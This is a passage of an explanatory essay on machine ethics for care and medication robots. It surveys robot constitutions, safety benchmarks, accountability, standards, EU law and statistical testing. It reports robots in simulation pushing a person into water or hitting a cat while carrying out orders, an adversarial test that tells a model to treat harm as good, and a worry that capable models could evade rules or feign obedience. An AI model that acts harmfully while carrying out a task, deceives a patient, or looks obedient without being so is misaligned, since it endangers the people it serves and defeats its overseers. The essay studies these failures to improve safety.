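A rival robot did better on the same bridge. Dargasz trained it in the usual way, with rewards for rescues and deliveries and a penalty for pushing, and it rescued everyone without pushing anybody. It had learned that people in this river stay afloat long enough for the bridge to clear. Dargasz considers this a weakness, because a robot that has adapted to one artificial river might wait too long beside a real one. Some evidence supports this worry. When Dargasz changed where people fell in, a robot of this type rescued someone in only 61 of the 791 runs that called for a rescue. But a lifeguard who knew how long someone could stay afloat would use that knowledge, since it is surely relevant to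 the decision.

The reason-based robot ignores such odds. Suppose it needs five steps to reach someone. The rescue succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if the person has a 10% chance of drowning at each step, and about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) if the chance is 30%. The robot would push a bystander out of the way in both cases. In Dargasz's tests at 30%, most rescues failed, and Dargasz accepts that odds like these might justify a different ranking.

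Even a sound rule did not guarantee good conduct. In another test, a person stood still on one of two bridges, and the robot learned to use the other. When Dargasz moved the person to the second bridge, the robot pushed them into the water 438 times in 1,000 runs, without detecting any conflict between its duties. The robot still had its rule against pushing, but the network that predicts which moves would push someone had learned from the old arrangement, so the shield let the robot walk into the person. After Dargasz retrained this network and the one that plans the route, the robot pushed nobody.

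### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

Writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines cannot act for the right reasons. They think moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules and requires abilities that machines lack in principle, such as moral imagination. They add that even if a machine always made the same decisions as a good person, something would be missing, because it would not make them for the right reasons. They compare the machine to a racist who joins a just war to kill people he hates. Even if he obeys the laws of war throughout, there seems to be something wrong with sending him.

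Dargasz's robot partly answers the point about reasons. It heads for the river because someone is in the water, in the sense that it would otherwise have continued its delivery. The racist soldier doesn't respond in this way to what justifies his killings, since he would be just as glad to kill the same people in an unjust war. Purves and colleagues could still say that the entry "person in water" in a computer's memory is not a reason *for* the computer, which doesn't care whether anyone drowns.

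That seems right, but how much it matters depends on the decision. Someone might reasonably insist that whoever decides to kill him should understand what killing is. A patient seems to have less reason to demand such understanding from a robot that brings his pills, as long as it responds to the facts that matter to him.

Engineers now control robots with language models, which have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can assess many everyday situations without a specific rule for each. This makes the older claim that machines can't go beyond a list of rules less convincing.

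### Robots that follow rules in ordinary language

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a common way to divide a robot's work between two models. A reasoning model monitors the room, talks to people, plans the steps of a task and directs an action model, which turns camera images and short instructions into movements.

Because the reasoning model takes instructions in plain English, it can also take moral rules that way, such as Asimov's Three Laws, which first appeared in his 1942 story *Runaround*. The first law forbids a robot from harming humans, the second requires it to obey human orders, and the third requires it to protect itself. When two laws conflict, the earlier one takes priority.

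In the story, a robot on Mercury has orders to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool. It runs in circles, caught between the order and the danger, until a man deliberately walks into the same danger and the first law takes over. As late as 2009, roboticists said they could not build such laws into a robot because nobody knew how to program a rule written in English. Today, engineers put the rules in front of each request they send to the model. A list of rules used in this way is a *robot constitution*.

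Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write constitutions themselves, as follows:

1. The team takes a photograph of an ordinary home or office, often from a robot's own camera.
2. A model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change.
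3. The model invents good and bad instructions for the new scene, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw on a table led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
4. A merging program goes through thousands of such rules. It keeps a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict.

The model can then amend the rules. It generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, adds a qualification, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases. Asimov's first law, for example, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit the result before any robot uses it.

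Given an instruction and a view of the scene, the model outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution, which rule it violates, and a suggested fix. When the instruction was to leave a kitchen while the stove was on, the model cited a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

### How much a constitution helps

The team's ASIMOV benchmark measures how often such answers agree with people's judgements. Its questions come from the altered photographs, American hospitals' injury reports, and moral dilemmas. Sermanet and colleagues tested each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, the model answered as usual. In adversarial mode, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution, so any agreement with people should come mostly from the constitution. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model.

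| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

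The best average was 84.3%, and amendment raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. But most of the benefit comes from protecting a robot whose model someone has corrupted. For a hospital whose model works normally, the relevant results are in the normal column, where the model scored 83.6% without a constitution. The 32 generated rules lowered this to 79.1%, and the best constitution in the table raised it by about four points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model without a constitution, because it had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether the instruction breaks a rule.

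Amending Asimov's laws made them worse in both modes. Sermanet and colleagues observe that rules become more general as the model amends them, and that general rules rely more on the model's own sense of right and wrong. An instruction to minimise harm is therefore not much use to a model that has been told harm is good.

The best constitution is also nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, so few patients will read it before agreeing to have the robot at their bedside. A constitution of about 12,500 characters did almost as well, with an average of 82.3%.

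In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg on the grounds that eggs are living things. Sermanet and colleagues treat the first objection as a failure of common sense and the second as raising a moral question on which people disagree.

Constitutions also leave conflicts between rules unresolved. One generated constitution tells the robot to respect people's privacy, to obtain consent before acting, and to report any concerns to the appropriate staff. If a patient refuses his pills and asks the robot not to tell anyone, these rules conflict. The constitution puts human safety and well-being first, but a patient's well-being arguably includes having his wishes respected. The model has to decide, and unlike with Dargasz's robot, nobody can look up the ranking it used.

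### Danger in words and danger in pictures

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed this with a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. One scenario comes from a hospital report about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury from four options (here, poisoning), rate its severity, and then identify the effect of a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once.

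The leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the type of risk in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were less accurate at predicting the effects of actions. The best scores were 74% for judging how an action would affect the risk and 66% for judging how severe the injury would be afterwards. Accuracy in recognising risks also fell by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5 when the scenarios were shown as videos instead of written descriptions.

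The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to objects in a picture. In a typical task, the model is told that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kilograms and has to point to the objects it may lift. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. Over 164 such tasks, violation rates ran from 38.6% for the best model to 75% for the worst. A weight limit is not an ethical principle, but a robot that ignores one could drop a heavy load on somebody.

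Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 more examples, teaching it to list every object and check each one against the limit before answering. Its violation rate fell below that of every other model they tested. Since so little training helped so much, the high rates probably reflect a gap in the models' training.

### Judging an action and performing it

Asking a model questions about danger tests only its judgement. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested whether models act on their judgements. They gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, control of a simulated robot arm in 91 dangerous household scenes. Many of the instructions sound harmless, such as "close the microwave" when a cat is in the way of the door. None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse.

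When Chang and colleagues asked whether carrying out an instruction would be risky, ten of the twelve models answered yes for more than 87% of the dangerous instructions. When the models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified closing the microwave as risky, but when it controlled the arm, it planned to avoid the cat, then closed the door and hit the cat.

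The models did especially badly in scenes with a risk of poisoning, such as putting medicine within a child's reach, where 61.1% of runs ended in the dangerous situation. A medication robot that ran on such a model might correctly describe the danger of leaving a tablet on a low table and still put one there because a patient asked it to.

Judging is easier partly because the question already mentions risk. A robot at work has to consider the risk without being prompted, while finding the handle and moving its arm. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the danger or the potential victim. Harm was also most common when the danger was visible only in the picture.

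A robot that notices a danger also has to stop, even though it was told to complete the task. If it goes ahead carefully instead, it has to predict where its own arm will go, and GPT-6 Astra's plan for the cat failed at this step.

The test probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they could be. Chang and colleagues set them to reason only briefly and did not mention safety in their general instructions, and a hospital could change both. The researchers did tell the models that the home was real, because otherwise the models often called a baby a doll before acting on it.

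Many robot agents also perceived hazards but failed to plan and act safely before these models existed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes this result from AgentSafe, an earlier benchmark of 1,350 hazardous tasks based on Asimov's laws.

Chang and colleagues tested eight action models that work without a reasoning model, and the models almost never refused an instruction. They had learned by imitating demonstrations of tasks, none of which included a refusal. They caused little harm, but only because they could rarely do what the instructions asked. When the team trained three of them further on harmless versions of the tasks, those three completed more of the safe tasks and also did more harm. A low rate of harm can therefore be a sign of a lack of skill, so a hospital should check how often a robot succeeds at safe tasks before it is reassured by a low rate of harm.

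### A reasoning model that supervises the robot

Google DeepMind's robot models of July 2026 include Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model meant to close this gap. It keeps monitoring while the action model moves the robot. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests it as a supervisor. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands to the robot, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

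Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and at detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume work only when the area was clear. This is progress because the model's judgement controlled the robot's movement. But "stop if a person is near" is an unusually simple rule, and a care robot can't follow it because it has to go near people to do its job.

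The robot also has to know how far along a task is. Hansen and Xu had the model sort video frames into five stages of completion, and it chose the right stage 57.4% of the time, more often than competing models. It was 91.3% accurate at picking out the moment when something happened. A medication robot would need both abilities to tell whether a patient has swallowed a pill or is still holding it in his cheek.

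For now, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical purposes, such as healthcare (model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026).

### Criteria for machines nobody can read

Nobody can inspect a language model's reasons the way they can inspect the ranking in Dargasz's robot. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that people should stop demanding to see a model's reasons and instead ask whether it reliably behaves as a good human would. He assumes that the model has no moral understanding and thinks this need not prevent its use.

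Brophy proposes ten criteria. The model should act in line with widely accepted norms, adjust to circumstances, keep to its values despite biases in its training data, withstand attacks, and work independently within ethical limits. It should also accept correction, give some insight into its reasoning, respect that people hold different moral views, and have enough moral imagination to go beyond its training data. The tenth criterion, trustworthiness, combines several of the others. He admits that many of these qualities are hard to measure.

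He does not require strict predictability, which Alaieri and Vellino thought essential, because language models can answer the same question in different ways and because he thinks good moral judgement needs some flexibility. He also accepts that a model's explanation may not describe what produced its decision, but he thinks it can still justify the decision if it stands up to public scrutiny. Such an explanation may satisfy a patient who wants to know whether a decision was defensible, but a nurse who wants to prevent the next mistake needs to know the actual cause, and a plausible but false explanation could mislead her.

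As an illustration, Brophy put imaginary dilemmas about a driverless bus to ChatGPT-4o and found its answers impressive. Given Chang and colleagues' results, good answers are weak evidence of how a model would drive the bus. Brophy's criteria are about behaviour, so the natural way to apply them is to watch what a model does when it has control and nobody has pointed out the danger.

Brophy is also sceptical of using fixed rules to supervise a language model. He thinks a capable model could evade them, or learn to look obedient without being obedient. This is a serious worry about rules that the model has to interpret, or that rely on its own account of what it is doing, but it applies less to a simple physical limit. If the robot can carry only one patient's current dose and the rest of the medicine stays in a cupboard that only a nurse can open, the robot can't fetch an extra dose for another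 patient, however persuasive the request.

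## The view that trust belongs with the people and institutions behind the robot

Some philosophers think that a patient who lets a robot judge when to tell his doctor about a refusal is really trusting the people who wrote the robot's principle, entered its settings and agreed to answer for it. Similarly, a patient who depends on a cupboard's lock to keep him safe also depends on the nurse who has to lock it. Some of these philosophers go further and argue that companies should not sell robots that make moral decisions.

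### The case against artificial moral agents

Philosophers in this debate call a machine that makes moral decisions on its own, as the medication robot does, an *artificial moral agent*. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that none of the reasons machine ethicists give for building such machines is good enough.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue against two reasons for giving robots moral reasoning. The first is that robots will inevitably work in places like hospitals, where a great deal is at stake. They answer that a machine can work there without having a moral role. For example, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on Corti, but the operator still makes the decision. The second reason is that moral reasoning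 would stop robots from hurting people. Lift doors and lawnmowers can hurt people too, and engineers dealt with that by adding sensors and guards. They argue that calling a robot "moral" when it is merely safe invites people to believe that it cares about them.

Machine ethicists have argued that the public will have more confidence in morally competent robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what exactly the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, it has to be open to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates, like those for fair trade goods. A company could do all of this for a robot with no moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to say that robots need moral reasoning because nobody can predict what they will do, and then ask the public to trust them.

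They conclude that machine ethicists have yet to justify their project. In the meantime, they want a moratorium on selling robots that can supposedly reason about ethics, though research could continue.

### What defenders reply

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety is sometimes not enough. (This is Malcolm Ryan, not the Ryan who thinks that nobody can trust AI.) A robot built only for safety might try to make sure a patient always takes his medicine, ignoring his right to refuse it. Fabio Fossa gives a similar example in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where eight authors answer the critique separately. A gravely ill patient with a clear mind decides to stop eating, but her robot keeps feeding her. It never injures her, so its conduct is safe, but many people would think it wrong.

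The critics could say that a robot should leave such decisions to a person, as Corti does. The medication robot could report every refusal to a nurse. But this rule settles a moral question too, because it gives no weight to a patient's wish to keep a refusal private. It moves the decision from the robot to whoever wrote the rule. That may well be an improvement, since a patient can ask that person to justify the rule. A ward with enough nurses might prefer this arrangement, but it is less attractive for someone who lives alone and would get a phone call every time he put off taking a vitamin pill.

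The defenders disagree about public trust. The Andersons think people will trust a robot that acts consistently and can state the principle behind its actions. Erica Neely points out that people trust one another without being transparent or perfectly consistent, and that anyone deciding whether to trust a machine would want to know who made it and why. Winfield, who built the robot that rescued others from a hole, sides with the critics on this point. He doubts that ethical robots would increase public trust, and says nobody will know without field trials. He thinks an elderly person will trust a robot that keeps doing what she expects, whether or not it has any ethics. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust is not an argument for or against moral robots. They add that a moral robot could be less trustworthy, for instance if its principles allowed it to deceive a patient with dementia into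 taking her medicine.

The critics seem to be right that public trust is a poor reason for building such robots. A better reason is that some useful jobs involve refusals, and somebody or something has to respond to them. The two sides are also closer on responsibility than the titles of their papers suggest. The Andersons would blame a machine's unethical behaviour on the people who designed and built it, and they would not let a machine act alone where ethicists disagree.

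### Humans as handlers

People who answer for a robot need to know it well. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that whoever is in charge of an opaque AI system should act as its *handler*, as a soldier does with a combat dog. Wood develops the idea for armed forces but thinks it suits other fields where mistakes can be fatal, such as medicine.

Nobody can read a dog's mind, so its handler relies on familiarity. She has a feel for when something is wrong and knows which situations are likely to make the dog misbehave. She also needs to know how it was trained. A Labrador trained for hunting and one trained to assist a blind person will both fetch on command, but the first will bolt after the object, while the second will take care not to put its owner in danger. Wood gives the handler of an AI system work at each stage of its life:

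- During training, she learns what data the system is learning from, sees what mistakes it makes and how engineers correct them, and tries to trick or break it.
- In use, she decides whether the situation is one the system can cope with, and she is responsible for what it does.
- Afterwards, she helps technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining.

A nurse might test a ward's medication robot for several weeks before it worked with patients. Playing a patient, she could mumble a refusal, pretend to be asleep, or promise to take her pills after lunch. If the robot treated that promise as a refusal, she would keep it away from patients who talk like that until the engineers had fixed it.

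Wood admits that AI systems differ from dogs in important ways. A networked system can repeat one mistake on many machines at once. Dogs go wrong because they are frightened or excited, whereas AI systems go wrong because of bad data or programming errors, so the warning signs are different. Handlers can also become too attached to their robots. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. A nurse who has grown fond of a robot may be slow to report its faults.

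Unlike a dog, a robot might change character overnight because of a software update, and the nurse would then have to get to know it again. Familiarity can also give people false confidence. Wood concedes that owners who know their pets well are not always good at predicting their behavior, and that a handler also needs some technical knowledge. A hospital could easily test the nurse's predictions by asking the nurse to write down what the robot will do in twenty situations and then trying them.

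Making one person responsible for a robot is fair only if that person has real control over it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) refers to research on "moral crumple zones", where human operators take the blame for accidents they could not entirely control. A nurse who looks after a dozen robots but is not allowed to switch any of them off would be in this position, and calling her their handler would make her position worse.

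### Standards for transparency and ethical risk

Patients and investigators need to know things about a robot that its handler cannot tell them. IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineers' association, sets levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft version. The table gives the draft's levels for two of the groups, as they apply to robots.

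| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log gives the time of each sensor reading, command and movement |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a recognised standard and includes major decisions |
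| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if …?" | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers provide tools for visualising the log |

Level 4 for users would be especially helpful for medication, because a patient could ask in advance what the robot would do if he refused a drug.

According to its publisher, BSI (2023), the British standard BS 8611 gives designers and managers guidance on reducing robots' *ethical hazards*, which include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. The article on the draft of IEEE 7001 describes an ethical risk assessment of an imaginary robot teddy bear. The assessment found that a child might come to believe that the bear cared for them, that parents might trust it too much, and that nobody could investigate an accident because the bear kept no log. A similar assessment of the medication robot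 might find that some patients swallow pills they don't want because they are afraid of disappointing it. An ordinary safety test would be unlikely to reveal this because the robot would not have broken or caused a physical accident.

### Recorders and accident investigation

*Robot Accident Investigation* opens with an imaginary accident. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about the house. Her family can find out what happened only from the manufacturer, which may not know or may be unwilling to tell them.

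Winfield and several colleagues therefore want every social robot to carry an *ethical black box*, which works like an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends that it also record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, so that investigators can see why the robot made a wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for the device. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. When the recorder's memory is full, it overwrites the oldest records.

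The draft requires every recorder to hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. The sample entry is for a Nao, the kind of robot the Andersons used, and gives Winfield's name and telephone number. But the field for the robot's decisions and its reasons for them is optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft without recording why the robot kept quiet when a patient missed a dose. A hospital should require that field. It should also copy the records regularly, because a missed dose may do harm that nobody notices for weeks, and by then the recorder may have overwritten the entry.

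Hospitals already have ways to investigate mistakes. *Robot Accident Investigation* says that the English National Health Service receives over two million reports of safety incidents a year, and that about 50,000 of these incidents cause moderate or severe harm or death. Investigators try to learn from the incidents and usually leave blame to others. In aviation, the information investigators collect may not be used to punish anyone, so that pilots and engineers will speak openly. The need for this protection is a problem for the view that trusting a robot means trusting the people who answer for it, because a doctor who expects to answer for a wrong setting has a reason to hide it. Separate inquiries into safety and liability would help, as long as the patient's family can get an answer from the liability inquiry.

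### Certification and assurance cases

An independent body certifies a robot by checking whether the robot complies with the rules that apply to it. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, list many standards a certifier might use, including ISO 13482 (2014), which covers the safety of personal care robots. They found that most existing standards contain little or nothing about machines that make their own decisions. They also note that a certifier sometimes has to know why a machine did something. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in memory needs a different repair from one that speeds to avoid a crash.

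Certifying such machines is still difficult. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. One of their case studies, a prototype called DAISY that helps assess emergency patients, avoids part of this problem because clinicians specified its rules, can examine its reasoning and make the final judgement.

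Where no standard covers a robot's ethics, its makers and users can still write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is fit for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written such cases about safety, and an *ethics assurance case* applies the method to ethical claims. Suppose a hospital wants to show that it is fair and safe to let the medication robot decide when to tell a doctor about a refusal. The hospital's case might rest on five smaller claims.

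| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The principle is fair to patients | Patients, nurses and ethicists agreed on it, and anyone who objects can have a nurse instead | Minutes of their meetings, including objections; patients' choices on admission |
| The program applies the principle correctly | A proof covers every combination of inputs | The proof, and an outside body's confirmation that it covers the version in use |
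| The robot has the right information | A second person checks each setting, and the robot asks again if an answer is unclear | Audits of settings; trials with people who mumble or have strong accents |
| A warning leads to action | If the doctor does not respond to an email in ten minutes, the robot calls the nurse in charge | Response times, including nights and weekends |
| Somebody will notice if any of this changes | A named nurse reviews the log every week and can withdraw the robot | Her reports, and a list of the times she withdrew it |

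Each piece of evidence in the table supports only a small part of the case. The proof is probably the most rigorous, but it bears on only one of the five claims. Small doubts also add up, so an assessor who is 95% confident of each claim should be only about 77% confident that all five are true (0.95⁵), if the doubts are independent.

The people who write an assurance case usually want to use the robot, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. The hospital could ask other people to challenge the case, ideally including a patient who has refused treatment and resented how staff responded.

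### What European law requires

None of the main European Union laws on AI and machinery specifies how a care robot should weigh a patient's health against his autonomy. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which still applies in December 2026, covers health and safety. A new Machinery Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027 and require makers to consider the psychological stress that working with a machine can cause. Where relevant, a machine whose behaviour evolves by itself will also have to respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do and why. If the maker intends the robot for a medical purpose, medical device law also applies.

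The EU's AI Act comes closer to ethics. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover a robot that scared confused patients into buying medicines they didn't need, if the purchases seriously harmed them. Since August 2026, makers have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems include automatic logs and human oversight, but these duties do not yet apply to AI built into products such as medical devices.

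A revised directive on product liability covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective program can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. But a patient whose only complaint is that the robot told his doctor something he wanted to keep private would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection. A hospital that obeys all these rules will still have to decide for itself which principle the robot should follow.

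### Labels, shared blame and missing evidence

Certificates can lead people to trust a robot more than they should. Under the draft of IEEE 7001, a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a maker could qualify by supplying a manual. The drafters warn that it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for each group. A physical safety certificate could also mislead if it appeared in a brochure next to the words "respects your choices". The drafters also mention a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, so even real transparency can lead to too much trust.

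An honest label would be narrow. It might state that an outside body confirmed in March that the robot applies the ward's published rule on refusals, that nobody has assessed its use with patients who have dementia, and that the certificate expires with the next software update. Regulators have a reason to require this wording because few marketing departments would choose it.

Responsibility can also spread so widely that nobody holds it. Suppose an update changes the robot's default setting to "no harm", a manager installs it without reading the notes, a doctor fails to correct the setting, and the nurse who should have checked it is off sick. Everyone involved can blame somebody else. Ryan feared that talk of trustworthy AI would let companies shift blame to the machine, but they can escape it just as easily when it is divided among people.

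Formosa and Ryan think the law can solve much of this problem. A dog's owner can be responsible for what it does without fully controlling it, and the law could likewise assign shares of responsibility to a robot's makers and owners. They cite a proposal to make all users of driverless cars pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the risks to others. They acknowledge that this may not satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished. A hospital would probably do best to give patients one person to complain to and to decide beforehand who answers for each kind of failure. It would create another crumple zone if the person named in the recorder had to answer for everything, including the manufacturer's mistakes.

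Even a hospital that accepts full responsibility needs to know what the robot will do. Patients trust the hospital and the hospital relies on the manufacturer, but someone must have examined the robot. Trusting an institution has an advantage, because a patient can't assess a proof or an audit, while a hospital can hire someone who can. But if the hospital has relied only on the manufacturer's marketing, its patients' trust is misplaced, even if the hospital sincerely promises to put things right. If a patient asks how the staff know that the robot will respect his refusal, telling him who handles complaints doesn't answer his question about the robot.

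## Whether tests can show that a robot keeps its principles

A hospital could try to answer that patient by testing the robot before it meets him. Actors could refuse pills in every way the staff can think of, and the hospital could publish how often the robot did the right thing. The hospital would need a standard for "the right thing" and some idea of how many trials are enough.

### Moral Turing tests

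In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. If the judge can't tell which is which, the machine passes. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a *moral Turing test*, in which the conversation is only about morality. People who disagree about ethical theory can still use it, because they don't have to settle whether Kant or Mill was right first.

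Allen, Varner and Zinser saw problems with the idea themselves. A machine can pass a conversation test by talking well about morality, but many people care more about what it does. They therefore considered a version in which the judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed. But a machine could fail this version by behaving noticeably better than people, so they suggested asking the judge which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes this *comparative* test if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person. A machine can still pass while doing some things that no decent person would do. A medication robot might be more patient than the nurses in 99 conversations and reveal a secret to a patient's daughter in the hundredth.

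In the Andersons' ethical Turing test, an ethicist and a machine consider the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's. The machine does not have to pose as a human. In 2014 the Andersons tried this on GenEth, a program that derives principles from cases. Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, each answered 28 multiple-choice questions, some of them about medication reminders. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The test measures agreement with experts directly, but the other 12% is hard to interpret because either the ethicists or the program could be wrong.

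Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016) that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morals. A machine can imitate good answers by deceiving the judge, or by reasoning that happens to work for the questions in the test. Imitating people is also too low a target for a machine that could do better. Suppose one robot accepts a patient's refusal of insulin because the patient understands the risk, and another accepts it because the patient sounds polite. They might give the same answers to all 28 questions, but the second would let a polite, confused patient go without insulin. Arnold and Scheutz want engineers to verify how the machine reaches its decisions.

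Language models have since made their objection more pressing. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral judgements written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness, so it passed the comparative test. But it failed the original test, because they did better than chance when asked to guess which judgements came from a computer. They may have recognised GPT-4's judgements because the quality was higher, which is the problem that had worried Allen, Varner and Zinser.

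Newer models write better than GPT-4, but a model can judge well and still act badly, as GPT-6 Astra's accident with the cat showed. The hospital therefore has to test how the robot acts.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that the robot's violation rate is *p*, and that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the chance of a violation in another. The probability that the robot gets through *n* trials without a violation is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

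(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The table applies this "rule of three" to a fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 200 relevant decisions a day, or 200,000 in all.

| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day in the fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|
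| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

A robot whose true rate was above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. That doesn't make it 95% likely that the true rate is below the bound, since that probability also depends on how good the robots seemed before the trials. The robots may be much better than the bound, but the trials can't establish that.

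Two violations a day is a lot if each one betrays a patient's confidence. To lower the bound to one violation a year across the whole fleet, the hospital would need about 219 million clean trials. A single robot doing one trial a minute, day and night, would take about seven months to finish 300,000 trials and more than 400 years to finish 219 million. Simulation is faster, but it brings back the reality gap between the model and the ward.

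A single violation raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the robot violates a principle once in 300,000 trials, it needs about 174,000 more trials without a violation to restore a bound of 1 in 100,000. If engineers repair the fault instead, they have changed the program, and the old trials count only for situations where the repair could not have affected the robot's behavior.

Small tests look weak by this standard. Even if the ethicists had agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions, they could still have disagreed with it on about 10% of similar questions.

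### When trials count for less

Trials often aren't independent. To reach 300,000 trials, a hospital might write 300 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times. If the robot always does the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 1 in 100.

Usually the repeats add something. If *m* is the number of runs of each scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between them (0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree), then *n* runs are worth roughly

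*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *m* = 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 runs are worth about 3,000, and the bound is roughly 1 in 1,000. More scenarios would help far more than more repeats.

Correlation also affects when violations happen. An average of two violations a day could mean that two patients are affected every day. But because robots that share a program also share its faults, it could also mean no violations for three months and then 180 on the morning after an update.

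The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Dargasz's robot began pushing a person into the river when that person stood on a different bridge. On a ward, the change might be a new drug or a patient who speaks another language.

A good average can also hide poor performance in a rare kind of case. Suppose one refusal in 10,000 is religious. A test of 300,000 typical refusals would contain about 30 religious ones. If the robot handled all 30 well, the bound for these patients would be about 1 in 10, although the bound for all patients was 1 in 100,000. The hospital could fix this by staging 3,000 religious refusals, but only if somebody had thought to treat them as a separate kind of case.

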